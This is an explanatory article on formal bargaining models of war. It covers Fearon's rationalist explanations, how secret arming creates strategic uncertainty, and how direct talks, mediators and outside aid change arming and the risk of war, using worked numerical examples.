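# Hidden Military Investment as a Cause of Uncertainty and War Between States

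## Bargaining, war and two kinds of uncertainty

Hidden military investment is spending on weapons, forces or military technology that a state conceals from its rivals. Political scientists study it as a possible cause of war. States often disagree about which of them is stronger, and this can keep them from reaching a peaceful settlement. Most formal theories of war take this disagreement as given. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argued that states create it themselves by arming and keeping their rivals uncertain about the result. Arming here means any costly investment that improves a state's prospects in war, from tanks to research. Investment in artificial intelligence may be a current example, since outsiders can observe only part of it.

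Nearly all of this work uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It treats each state as a single actor that weighs gains against losses. In reality, leaders misjudge, and the harm from a war often falls on soldiers and citizens rather than on the leaders who ordered it. Theorists deliberately set both facts aside to find out whether war could still happen without them.

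### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, such as territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would have a 60% chance of winning, and the war would do damage worth 10 to each side. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A on average, and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more than 50 to war. B should prefer any that leaves it more than 30, so A must get less than 70. The divisions that give A between 50 and 70 are therefore better for both states than war, and together they form the bargaining range.

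The political scientist James Fearon generalized this result in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Let p be the probability that A wins, and let c_A and c_B be each side's cost of fighting as a fraction of the prize. The range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists whenever fighting is costly for at least one side.

Differences in power shift the range but do not eliminate it. If A were certain to win, war would be worth 90 to A, but A would still let B keep up to 10 to avoid the fighting. Peace is also possible when the existing border lies outside the range, as Slantchev (2014) shows in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. One state then prefers war to the status quo, but the other would rather give up some territory than fight, so the border moves without a war.

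Many familiar explanations of war are therefore incomplete. Even if no world government prevents war, or one side expects to gain more from fighting than it loses, A and B would still do better to settle at 60, so we still need to explain why they don't. Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon accepted that indivisible prizes could in principle cause war but thought them rare, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

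### Bargains that states cannot promise to keep

Fearon found two better answers. One is the commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself to a bargain it will later want to break, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce it.

Surprise attacks are an example of how this can ruin every bargain. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it strikes first, but only 45% if B does. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. A division would have to give the two sides a total of 110 to keep both from attacking, but the prize is worth only 100. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, since they cannot both strike first, but neither can trust the other to respect them. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is ever this large in practice. He did not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they apparently held extreme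 views about that advantage. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of acceptable bargains and make other problems worse.

Strategic territory can raise the same difficulty. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. Preventive war, which a state starts now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, is another example. War can break out in any of these cases even if no one is mistaken or uncertain about the balance of power.

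### Strength that a rival cannot see

Fearon's other answer does depend on uncertainty. It starts from private information, meaning something one state knows and its rival does not, such as its own strength.

In a version of the first example, B makes a single offer, which A can accept or answer with war. If B knows that A has a 60% chance of winning, it offers 50 and A accepts, on the assumption that a state accepts an offer that exactly matches what war would bring. In a second case, A may secretly be stronger, with an 80% chance of winning. War is worth 70 to a strong A, and only 10 to B. B cannot tell which A it faces, but puts the chance of a strong one at 25%. B's choice is between offering 50, which only the weaker A would accept, and offering 70, which either would accept.

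| B's offer to A | If A is ordinary (75%) | If A is strong (25%) | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A accepts, B keeps 50 | A fights, B gets 10 | 40 |
| 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |

B does better with the low offer, as it would whenever it put the chance of a strong A below one half. B makes no error in choosing the offer that suits the A it probably faces, yet that offer leads to war one time in four. Even then a peaceful bargain was possible, since a strong A and B would both have preferred any division between 70 and 90 to war.

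A strong A could announce its strength, but an ordinary A would make the same announcement, because it would gain 20 if B believed it. Fearon called this an incentive to misrepresent. He proved, for a model much like this one, that a statement that does not itself change either side's payoffs does not change the risk of war, so long as the side making the demand does not choose it at random. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Acts such as mobilising troops are more convincing, because a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to take them, but they can themselves make war more likely.

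Fearon's own formal model concerns hidden costs of war, and it has the same trade-off between a better deal and a greater risk. Let A make the demand this time, and let both sides agree that A would win with a probability of 60%. A does not know B's cost of fighting, which could be anything from 0 to 20 with equal likelihood. A demand of 60 is safe. Each extra unit that A demands brings it one more if B gives in, but adds five percentage points to the chance of war. The two effects balance at a demand of 65. B then fights a quarter of the time, and A averages 61.25, slightly more than the safe 60. In general, write H for the probability that B's cost lies below a given level and h for the corresponding density. Unless the best demand lies at one of the extremes, it is the x that satisfies

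h(x − p) / (1 − H(x − p)) = 1 / (x − p + c_A).

Hidden costs are a milder problem than hidden strength. In this example, a rule that fixed the division at 60 would keep the peace, because B could not gain by fighting, however low its costs. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, compared the two kinds of hidden information without assuming any particular order of offers and replies. Some bargaining procedures never end in war when states are unsure only about each other's costs, but when they are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of war are fairly low, every procedure that lets states refuse a settlement carries some risk of war. The second result matters for secret arming, which changes a state's strength.

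It is less clear how often hidden strength has caused real wars. Fearon's main example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the quality of its own army. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled Japan's plan.

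Yet Fearon also gave evidence against putting too much weight on this mechanism. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of such reasoning in any crisis, although leaders very often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that ordinary limits on human judgement might explain more of the disagreement about power. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected that uncertain states must sometimes stay at peace, so an observer cannot tell from uncertainty alone which crises will end in war. In the table, the same belief and the same offer lead to peace three times in four, and a theory based on uncertainty alone can predict at most how often war occurs.

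### Where the uncertainty comes from

The example assumed a 25% chance that A was strong without explaining where that chance came from. Most models likewise assign each state a "type" at random, and each state sees only its own. This works well for some facts about a country, such as how much its people would suffer in a war, but less well for military strength, because governments decide how much of it to have. Japan's hidden advantage in 1904 came in part from a decade of reform, training and investment. Fearon thought that the urge to conceal capabilities could explain some disagreements about power, but added that "the theoretical logic has not been worked out."

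The alternative is to start with a hidden action, a choice the rival cannot see, such as a secret decision to arm. Both states may know everything at the start, and uncertainty appears only once one of them has acted out of sight. Economists call this uncertainty endogenous because the states' own choices produce it. By the time bargaining begins, hidden types and hidden action can look identical to B, which in either case faces an A of unknown strength. But a theorist who starts with types can assume any value for B's 25%, whereas with hidden action the value has to match what A would choose, given the cost of arming and the offer A expects from B.

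In *Investment and Bargaining*, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2010) asked which patterns of uncertainty could result from rational investment decisions. They found that arbitrarily close to any bargaining problem is another that such decisions could not produce. In one standard model of a buyer and a seller, they ruled out the convenient assumption that all valuations are equally likely. A conclusion about war that depends on a pattern of beliefs that a theorist has simply assumed may therefore describe a situation that states would never create.

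A state can create private information by learning about its own strength, as well as by arming. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn this, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests, while its rival cannot tell whether it has done so. In the model, war is most likely when learning has a moderate cost, even though the state learns less often than when learning is cheap. Researchers therefore cannot assume a simple correlation between uncertainty and war, because it can be positive or negative when states choose how much private information to have.

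### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

Theorists look for an equilibrium to work out what a state would secretly choose when its rival is trying to guess that choice. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the table, B's offer of 50 is part of an equilibrium in which an ordinary A accepts and a strong A refuses. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and this one leads to war when A is strong.

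Some games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single action. Suppose an attacker can cross a mountain range by a northern or a southern pass, and a defender can guard only one. If the attacker's pass is unguarded, the attacker gains 2 in the north, where the land is richer, or 1 in the south, and the defender loses the same amount. If it is guarded, the attacker gains nothing. If the attacker always went north, the defender would always guard the north, and the attacker would then do better in the south. Any other predictable plan fails in the same way.

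The solution is a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to several actions so that a rival cannot predict which one will follow. Each player's probabilities make the other player's two options equally good. The defender guards the north two thirds of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 2/3 at either pass (2 × 1/3 in the north and 1 × 2/3 in the south). The attacker goes north only one third of the time, although the north is worth more, so the defender expects to lose 2/3 whichever pass it guards.

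In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi answered two objections to the idea that governments choose at random. The first is that many people find it hard to believe that cabinets decide on military programmes by chance. The second is that a player who expects the same from both actions has no reason to keep to the exact odds. Harsanyi reasoned that no two situations are quite alike, and that each player knows small things about its own payoffs that the other does not. The attacker's commander may have heard that the northern road is muddy, and the defender may have a barracks that needs repair. Each side then has a definite reason for its choice, but the choice still looks random to the other side.

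Suppose each player has a private reason to favour or avoid the north, worth at most 0.03 either way, with every value in that range equally likely. The attacker then goes north about 34% of the time and the defender guards it about 67% of the time, close to the original one third and two thirds. As the private reasons shrink towards zero, these probabilities approach the original ones. Similarly, the probability that a state has a secret programme can represent a rival's ignorance of budget quarrels or a persuasive general within that state, even if the state does not choose at random.

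Harsanyi's reading slightly blurs the line between the two kinds of uncertainty, because it reintroduces some private information at the start. But even trivial private facts can leave a lot of doubt about a rival's strength. Older theorists had seen mixing as deliberate concealment, and Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combined that view with Harsanyi's. In their version, each player's private information is its own estimate of how likely the opponent is to discover its strategy. The player randomises deliberately, and the opponent is also unsure which odds it is using. This fits secret arming fairly well, since a government that hides a programme has to consider the chance that its rival will discover it.

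## Models in which states arm in secret before they bargain

Meirowitz and Sartori start with two states that know everything about each other. Each state then invests in its military without seeing what the other invests. Next, the two bargain over their dispute, and if the talks fail, they fight a war whose result depends on both investments.

Meirowitz and Sartori showed that in a large class of these models, states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their strength. They used this result to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

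*Investing in Failure*, a later draft by Meirowitz and Ramsay, summarises the theorem. A peaceful equilibrium exists if and only if a strong condition holds. An equilibrium carries a risk of war if and only if it involves randomised arming (a mixed strategy).

### Why peace unravels

Suppose both states arm and expect to settle. Arms cost money, and in these models they are useful only in a war. The rival cannot see them, so the settlement cannot depend on whether they exist. Either state could therefore save the money by not arming and still receive the same settlement, so neither can count on the other to be armed.

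*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) states as a general rule that if arming is a hidden action, there is no equilibrium in which states sometimes arm but never fight. Hidden arms therefore cannot deter. The paper's example is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union's doomsday machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it.

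Disarmed peace has the opposite weakness. If each state trusted the other to stay unarmed, either could secretly arm, reject the settlement and fight an unprepared rival. The costs determine whether this is tempting, and the strong condition comes from this.

We can work out what such a condition requires. By the argument about armed peace, an equilibrium without war must also be one without arms. Let the settlement give the two states shares t₁ and t₂ of a prize worth 1. Write pᵢ(a, 0) for what state i would get on average from a war after secretly investing a against a rival that has invested nothing, and cᵢ(a) for the cost of that investment. If either state can start a war at will, state i keeps the peace only if

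tᵢ ≥ pᵢ(a, 0) − cᵢ(a) for every possible a.

The two shares add up to 1, so peace is possible only if the two states' best secret build-ups are together worth no more than 1. Peace was impossible in the earlier example of surprise attack for the same reason, since the two sides together needed 110 from a prize of 100.

The condition holds if arms are very expensive. It also holds if war is so destructive that even victory over an unarmed rival is not worth having. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, credit Meirowitz and Sartori with showing that overwhelming costs of war can prevent war even when states choose their own arms. If arms are not expensive enough and war is not destructive enough, a state can neither stay unarmed with certainty nor arm with certainty and then settle. It therefore arms with some probability, which leaves its rival unsure of the state's military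 strength.

### An example with two levels of strength

Meirowitz and Ramsay give a small example in which each state is either weak or armed. Under a fixed rule, each state can accept half of a prize worth 1, and if either refuses, they fight. Their example uses letters for the payoffs, but these numbers meet its conditions. In a war, each state gets 0.3 if both are weak and 0.2 if both are armed. If only one is armed, it gets 0.8 and the weak one gets 0.1.

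A weak state accepts half, since it would get less from any war. An armed state refuses, because refusing changes the outcome only if the other state accepts. In that case the other state is weak, and the armed state gets 0.8 from war instead of 0.5.

Now let each state secretly choose whether to arm, at a cost of c. Against a weak rival, arming raises a state's result by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8. Against an armed rival it raises the result by only 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the rival arms with probability p, the average gain is

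0.3(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.3 − 0.2p.

A state is willing to randomise only if this gain exactly equals the cost, so p = (0.3 − c)/0.2. War occurs unless both states are weak, so its probability is 1 − (1 − p)². (The draft misprints this as (1 − p)², which is the probability of peace, and there is a similar slip in its formula for the average result.)

| Cost of arming | Chance that each state arms | Chance of war | Each state's average result |
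|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 44% | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 75% | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 75% | 94% | 0.20 |

Cheaper arms leave both states worse off. When arming costs 0.15, each state ends up with 0.20 on average, but both would get 0.50 if they stayed weak and accepted the offer. Neither can trust the other to stay weak, because a state that secretly armed against a weak rival would get 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

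The example also shows what can go wrong when a theorist assigns strength by chance. If we assumed that each state was armed with a probability of one half, the chance of war would be 75%, whatever the cost of arming. But the states would choose that probability only if arming cost exactly 0.20.

Assuming fixed odds that each state is armed can also mislead us about the effect of a change in the payoffs from war. Suppose an armed state's payoff from fighting a weak one rises from 0.80 to 0.85. With fixed odds, the chance of war stays at 75% and each state does slightly better on average. If states instead choose whether to arm, at a cost of 0.25, the same change raises the chance that each arms from 25% to 40% and the chance of war from 44% to 64%. Each state's average payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.34.

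The fixed offer is unrealistic, though, and this matters when arming costs less than 0.1. Arming is then always worthwhile as long as armed states refuse the offer, so war can occur without any uncertainty, with both states sure to arm and fight. Each would prefer half the prize to the 0.2 it gets from war, but accepting is pointless if the other is going to refuse. Negotiators who knew that both sides were armed should be able to reach a better outcome. The link between war and randomised arming therefore depends on talks succeeding when the states know each other's strength. Meirowitz and Ramsay accordingly claim it only for "many standard bargaining games".

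### When the rival can adjust its offer

In the previous section's example, B put the chance that A was secretly strong at 25% and offered A either 50 or 70 out of 100. The 25% was arbitrary, so we now let A secretly choose whether to arm. Arming costs 10 and raises what A can expect from war from 50 to 70. A more realistic B would also adjust its offer to the chance that A has armed. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) solved a model of this kind in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, in which only one side arms and the other makes a single offer.

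The 25% probability cannot be correct. If B believed it, B would always offer 50. A would then do best to arm and fight, which is worth 70 − 10 = 60, so A would always arm and B's belief would be wrong. A also cannot be certain to arm, because B would then offer 70, and A could accept that without having bought any arms.

In equilibrium, each state must keep the other indifferent between its two options. B is indifferent between offering 50 and offering 70 only if A arms half the time. An offer of 50 then leaves B with 50 if A is unarmed and 10 if A is armed, an average of 30, which is also what B keeps if it offers 70. A is indifferent between arming and staying unarmed only if staying unarmed brings it 60 on average, so B must make each offer half the time. War breaks out when A is armed and B offers 50, which happens a quarter of the time.

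A has no reason to reveal whether it is armed. An armed A can expect 70 whether B concedes or A has to fight, so it gains nothing by proving its strength. An unarmed A gets more than 50 only because B is unsure. B averages 30, the same as if it always conceded 70. War occurs a quarter of the time and destroys 20, and A spends 10 on arms half the time, so the two states together lose 10 on average, half to war and half to arms.

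A higher cost of arming can raise the risk of war. If the cost rises from 10 to 16, A still arms half the time, because that keeps B indifferent. But B now makes the low offer 80% of the time, which raises the risk of war from 25% to 40%. A stops arming only when the cost passes 20, and the risk then drops to zero.

In the two-level example, each increase in the cost of arms made war less likely, because the offer was fixed and the states armed less often. A rival that can adjust its offer can instead exploit A's higher costs by bargaining harder.

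*Dispute Resolution Institutions* has another procedure, in which both states arm and then make demands at the same time. Over a middle range of costs, war breaks out only if both states have armed, and more expensive arms reduce both arming and war. An arms embargo could therefore raise or lower the risk of war, depending on how the states bargain. The direction of such effects is much less certain than the existence of the risk.

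Meirowitz and Ramsay did find a relationship that holds for any bargaining procedure. They let states choose any level of arms, not just one of two. At any level that a state is willing to choose, the cost of a little more must equal what it would add to the state's result in war, counting only the cases in which war happens. The relationship is simplest if the extra benefit does not depend on the rival's arms. Let g′(a) be the extra benefit in war at level a, and c′(a) the extra cost. Then

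probability of war, given a = c′(a) / g′(a).

If another unit of arms costs 1 and adds 4 to the result of a war, a state that chooses that level of arms must face a 25% risk of war. It would buy fewer arms if the risk were lower and more if it were higher. The same logic applies when A chooses whether to arm, since arming costs 10 and gives A an advantage of 20 in war, and an armed A fights half the time. If there were no risk of war, any money spent on hidden arms would be wasted.

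Bargaining can succeed even when investment is hidden. *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency* (Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2016) studies a buyer and a seller who each secretly invest in how much an item will be worth to them. For example, two technology companies might each adapt their products to use a search algorithm that one could sell to the other. Private information normally prevents some worthwhile sales. But a buyer would not invest to reach a valuation at which it could never buy, so the cases in which a worthwhile sale would fail never arise.

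This result assumes that the two sides use the best available trading rule, given what they expect each other to have invested. Arms also differ from the investments in that model. They worsen the rival's prospects if bargaining fails, and they yield a return only through that failure, which destroys part of the prize.

### Arms that the rival can see

Randomised arming does not by itself create private information. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) model countries that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to go to war. An earlier version of the paper (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) explains that in each period both countries divide their resources between arms and consumption, see each other's arms, and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose again in the next period. After a war, the winner takes part of the loser's future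 output. The basic model has no bargaining, and neither country can commit to not attacking.

The result depends on how costly war is. If it is costly enough, neither country needs to arm and peace can last forever. If it is very cheap, the countries can end up fighting even when they are evenly matched, because one war saves them from paying for arms year after year. Between these extremes they randomise, and war comes sooner or later at an unpredictable time. In one example the middle range runs from an eighth to a half of the resources a country has in one period. (In that example the winner takes half of the loser's future output, and countries value each period half as much as the one before.)

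Within the middle range, countries arm in one of three ways. Jackson and Morelli call the lightly armed countries doves, which never attack but are sometimes attacked. Hawks are heavily armed, and they sometimes attack but are never attacked. Deterrents have enough arms to keep hawks from attacking, though arming to that level would not be worthwhile if they faced only weaker countries.

Deterrents are necessary for a less obvious reason. If there were only hawks and doves, a hawk would have to do at least as well as a dove when facing a dove, or states would have no offensive reason to become hawks. A hawk would also do better than a dove when facing another hawk, because hawks attack doves but not each other. No state would then choose to be a dove. Deterrents prevent this because hawks do not attack them, which makes being a hawk less worth the expense.

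This model and Meirowitz and Sartori's both rule out permanent peace over a range of costs, but for different reasons. A country at peace with an equally armed rival can trim its forces slightly when arms are visible, because the rival sees the cut but does not think it worth going to war over. If arms are hidden, the country can disarm completely without the rival noticing.

War in Jackson and Morelli's model also has a different cause, which is that the countries cannot make a binding agreement (Fearon's commitment problem). A country may be unable to predict its rival's arms, but it knows them exactly by the time it decides whether to fight. For a country to have private information about its arms, its choices must be secret as well as unpredictable.

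A stronger military advantage also has opposite effects in the two models. In a version with three fixed levels of arms, raising the chance that a hawk defeats a dove makes war rarer, because countries choose the deterrent level more often. In the two-level example with hidden arms, a larger reward for catching a weak rival makes war more common. Whether arms are hidden may not explain all of this difference, because the first model has repeated periods and no bargaining, while the second has a single round with a fixed offer.

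The timing of arms decisions matters as much as their visibility. Jackson and Morelli contrast their result with a 1993 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which countries take turns adjusting their forces. Each country knows that its rival will see its choice and respond before it can adjust again. Both settle at predictable levels of arms and never fight. Jackson and Morelli conclude that war becomes unavoidable if some part of a country's military is not yet fixed when its rival responds.

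### Visible spending with a hidden result

In the models so far, the secret is whether a state armed. *Dispute Resolution Institutions* also includes another interpretation of the probability of arming, q, in which a state invests openly in a military technology that may or may not work. The investment makes the state strong with probability q and otherwise leaves it weak. It costs qk, where k is the cost of certain success.

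In the two-level example with a cost of 0.25, each state would spend 0.0625 on research with a 25% chance of success. Its rival could see the budget and know the exact odds, but the chance of war would still be 44% as long as the rival could not learn whether the research had worked. This makes randomised arming much less odd, since no government has to choose at random whether to arm. A state can also publish its research budget and still leave its rivals unsure of its strength.

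Meirowitz and colleagues say that whether the rival sees the level of investment then makes no difference to their analysis. This is true of the two-level example, where the offer is fixed and an armed state refuses it whatever the odds, but not of every bargaining procedure.

Suppose A openly invests slightly more than 5 in a project with slightly more than an even chance of making it strong. B sees the investment but not the result. B now does better by offering 70, which A accepts whether or not the project has worked. A is left with almost 65, compared with 60 when it armed in secret, and there is no war. Visible spending can win a concession when the rival can respond to it, even if the result stays hidden. To apply the theory to a real programme, we therefore need to ask separately what rivals know about the investment and what they know about its result.

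### How much secrecy the result needs

Real rivals usually know something about each other's forces. *Dispute Resolution Institutions* notes that its results still hold when states have partial information, as long as some of each state's strength remains private. This shows that a risk of war can persist, but not how large it is.

*Third Party Intervention* has a direct test. Suppose there is a probability z that B finds out whether A has armed before making its offer. If B finds an unarmed A, it offers only 50, so staying unarmed becomes less attractive. To keep A indifferent, B must be more generous when it has found out nothing. In the running example, with arming at a cost of 10, the risk of war is

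(10 − 20z) / 40, for values of z up to one half.

With no chance of discovery, the risk of war is 25%. A 25% chance of discovery lowers the risk to 12.5%, and a 50% chance removes it. Up to that point, A still arms half the time. Better information makes war less likely here without making A less likely to arm, so a rival's continued investment would not show that inspections had failed.

When z is above 50%, the formal result in *Third Party Intervention* keeps the chance of arming at one half, but this cannot be right. If z is 60%, an unarmed A gets only 58 on average, even if an uninformed B always offers 70. Arming gets A 60 after the cost of the arms, so A always arms. B expects this and offers 70, and there is no war. Armed peace broke down earlier because A could secretly save the cost of its arms, but it lasts here because B would too often discover that A had not armed.

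The unravelling also depends on that saving being worthwhile. A state that would have made the same investment anyway, for reasons unrelated to war, has nothing to gain by secretly cancelling it. The relevant cost of arming is therefore its cost minus any benefits unrelated to war.

Limiting states to two levels of strength matters less. Meirowitz and colleagues also let A choose any amount of arms up to a maximum, and again found no equilibrium in which A chooses one predictable amount. When the cost of arms and their value in war both rise linearly with the amount, A chooses only the minimum or the maximum, and the results are the same as before.

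The assumption that states arm once and bargain once is harder to assess. In a longer relationship, states might keep each other to an agreement by threatening to punish cheating, but they can't detect cheating if arming is completely secret. The one-round models also treat war as a single gamble, whereas Jackson and Morelli point out in *The Reasons for Wars* that fighting reveals how strong each side is. If the states can make enforceable agreements, a war that began because of uncertainty could then end early, while one caused by a commitment problem may last until one side wins or the losses become unbearable. Secret arming therefore explains why a war starts better than it explains why the war continues for years.

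In all the models in this section, states finish any arming before they bargain. A rival that discovers a programme earlier can also attack before the arms are ready.

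## Models of how peace talks and mediation affect secret arming

The risk of war in these models depends partly on how states bargain, so better diplomacy might reduce it. But states anticipate negotiations when they decide whether to arm. If the danger of war discourages them from arming, reducing that danger can encourage them to arm. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions*, Meirowitz and colleagues find that direct talks can increase both arming and war, while a certain kind of mediator reduces both.

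### Bargaining without talks

Two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each secretly chooses whether to arm, at a cost of k. War shrinks the prize to v. Equally strong states have equal chances of winning, but an armed state beats an unarmed one with probability p. Both states then make their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the prize, the states fight. Otherwise, each state gets what it demanded plus half of anything left over.

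Many of the results depend on one ratio:

γ = (pv − 1/2) / (1/2 − v/2).

The top line is what an armed state gains by fighting an unarmed one instead of accepting half the prize. The bottom line is what it loses by fighting another armed state instead of accepting half.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, war reduces it to 75, and an armed state beats an unarmed one 90% of the time. Fighting is then worth 67.5 to an armed state if its rival is unarmed and 37.5 if its rival is armed. Compared with an even split of 50, the gain is 17.5 and the loss is 12.5, so γ, the ratio of gain to loss, is 1.4.

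Suppose arming costs 11.25. In the equilibrium that is best for the two states, an armed state demands 67.5 and an unarmed one demands 32.5, so they fight only if both are armed. Two unarmed states split the remaining 35 equally, so each gets 50. Arming therefore gains a state 17.5 against an unarmed rival (67.5 instead of 50) but only 5 against an armed one (37.5 instead of 32.5). The average gain equals the cost if the rival arms half the time, so each state arms with a probability of 50%, and the risk of war is 25%.

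This pattern lasts only if the chance of arming is between about 41% and 58%. If armed rivals were rarer, an unarmed state would risk demanding more. If they were more common, even an armed state would settle for half.

### Why direct talks can lead to more war

In a version of the model with talks, the two states decide whether to arm, then meet and tell each other whether they are armed. Neither can check the other's claim. An unarmed state is tempted to claim that it is armed, because an unarmed rival would then concede 67.5. Talks can reveal the truth only if lying is risky, so two states that both claim to be armed must sometimes go to war.

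States can end up at war because talks sometimes break down for reasons that neither side controls. If each state comes to expect the other to demand nearly everything, neither gains by asking for less. As an example of a breakdown outside either side's control, Meirowitz and colleagues mention the 1995 assassination of Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, which contributed to the failure of the Oslo peace process. In their model, talks would not reduce the risk of war without the possibility of such breakdowns, even if arms were fixed.

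Suppose talks allow two armed states to agree on equal shares 10% of the time. If each state still armed half the time, the risk of war would fall from 25% to 22.5%. But talks also make arming safer, because two armed states no longer always fight. Each state therefore arms more often, 56% of the time, and the risk of war rises to 28%.

States don't always arm because the gain from arming doesn't always exceed its cost. In this example, the two are equal only if an armed state has to fight half the time, with or without talks. Talks lead each state to arm more often, and an armed state is still just as likely to fight, so war becomes more common.

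Meirowitz and colleagues prove this for all talks that would make peace more likely at any given level of arming. Their main proof requires γ to be at least 1 (an online appendix covers lower values) and the cost of arming to satisfy

(1 − v)γ/2 × γ/(γ + 1) ≤ k ≤ (1 − v)γ/2 × (γ + 1)/(γ + 2).

In the example, k must be between 10.2 and 12.4. When γ is at least 1, the range is always fairly narrow, with an upper end at most a third above its lower end. Once arming costs more than 17.5, both states can stay unarmed and at peace, so talks cannot improve the outcome. The result shows that talks can backfire, but it gives little reason to think they usually do.

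### What a mediator can do

The mediator in the model has no inspectors, money or troops. Each state privately tells the mediator whether it is armed, and the mediator then proposes a division or walks away. Meirowitz and colleagues work out which proposals would make peace most likely. With the numbers above, the mediator would do the following:

- If both states are unarmed, propose half each.
- If only one is armed, usually propose 67.5 for the armed state and 32.5 for the other, but propose half each 9% of the time.
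- If both are armed, propose half each 16% of the time, and otherwise walk away, which leads to war.

An armed state that receives a proposal of half cannot tell whether its rival is armed. It puts the chance that the rival is armed at 58%, which makes fighting worth exactly 50, so it accepts. If it knew the rival was unarmed, it would insist on 67.5.

This secrecy helps unarmed states. An unarmed state that admits its weakness directly to an armed rival gets 32.5, but one that admits it to the mediator sometimes gets 50. Unarmed states therefore have less reason to lie, and the mediator doesn't have to break off talks as often. If each state armed half the time, direct talks could settle at most 18% of the meetings between armed states without encouraging lies, but a mediator could settle 43%.

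Mediation also makes arming less attractive. Armed states get no more on average than they would from fighting, while unarmed states do better than they would without a mediator. The table compares the three procedures, again assuming that direct talks settle 10% of the meetings between armed states.

| Procedure | Risk of war if arming stayed at 50% | Chance that each state arms | Resulting risk of war | Combined result for both states |
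|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 25% | 50% | 25% | 82.5 |
| Direct talks | 22.5% | 56% | 28% | 80.6 |
| Mediation | 14% | 44% | 17% | 85.8 |

With a mediator, the risk of war is slightly higher after states reduce their arming than it would have been had arming stayed at 50%. When more rivals are unarmed, pretending to be armed is more tempting, so the mediator has to end the talks more often to discourage it.

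The mediator tries only to settle the dispute at hand, since the states have already armed by then. But Meirowitz and colleagues show that an institution that also aimed to discourage arming could do no better, unless it had its own information or could pay or punish the states. It could not give armed states less than they would get from fighting. In the example, hidden arming therefore still leads to war 17% of the time even with the best mediator, a third less often than without talks.

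These benefits depend on a mediator who will actually walk away from two armed states and let them fight, and on states that are unlikely to resume talks on their own afterwards. Meirowitz and colleagues show that small departures from these assumptions do not matter. They also interviewed Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had taken part in mediation connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators know they must be able to threaten to quit. One interview is weak evidence for such a demanding assumption, since a mediator who wants peace has an obvious reason to stay.

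The mediator's advantage also depends on what the states are hiding. Earlier work found that a mediator with no independent information adds nothing if each state hides only its own cost of war. A rival's costs don't affect what a state can expect from fighting, but the rival's strength does, so a mediator can influence the state's decision by leaving it unsure how strong the rival is.

### When outsiders change the costs of war

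Outsiders can also send weapons, advisers or humanitarian aid. In 2005, United Nations members agreed that the world has a responsibility to protect people from atrocities such as genocide, even inside a sovereign state. Critics worried that weaker groups would take more risks if they expected to be rescued. In *Third Party Intervention* (2022), Meirowitz and colleagues examine how expected help changes secret arming and bargaining.

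They use the one-sided model from the previous section, in which A can secretly arm at a cost of 10, B offers either 50 or 70, and the risk of war is 25%. In general, let D be the damage done by a war against an armed A (20 in the example), and G the amount that arming adds to A's result in war (also 20). As long as arming costs less than G,

probability of war = k / (D + G).

Suppose A and B expect outside aid to halve the damage from war, from 20 to 10. War is then worth 55 to A if A is unarmed and 75 if it is armed. B has less to fear from war, so it will make the generous offer only if A is more likely to be armed. The probability that A arms rises from 50% to 67%, and the risk of war rises from 25% to 33%.

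Military aid can reduce or increase the risk, depending on whether it helps an armed or an unarmed A:

| Expected help | Chance that A arms | Chance that B makes the low offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Damage from war is halved | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| An armed A wins 90% of the time, not 80% | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| An unarmed A wins 65% of the time, not 60% | 43% | 67% | 29% |

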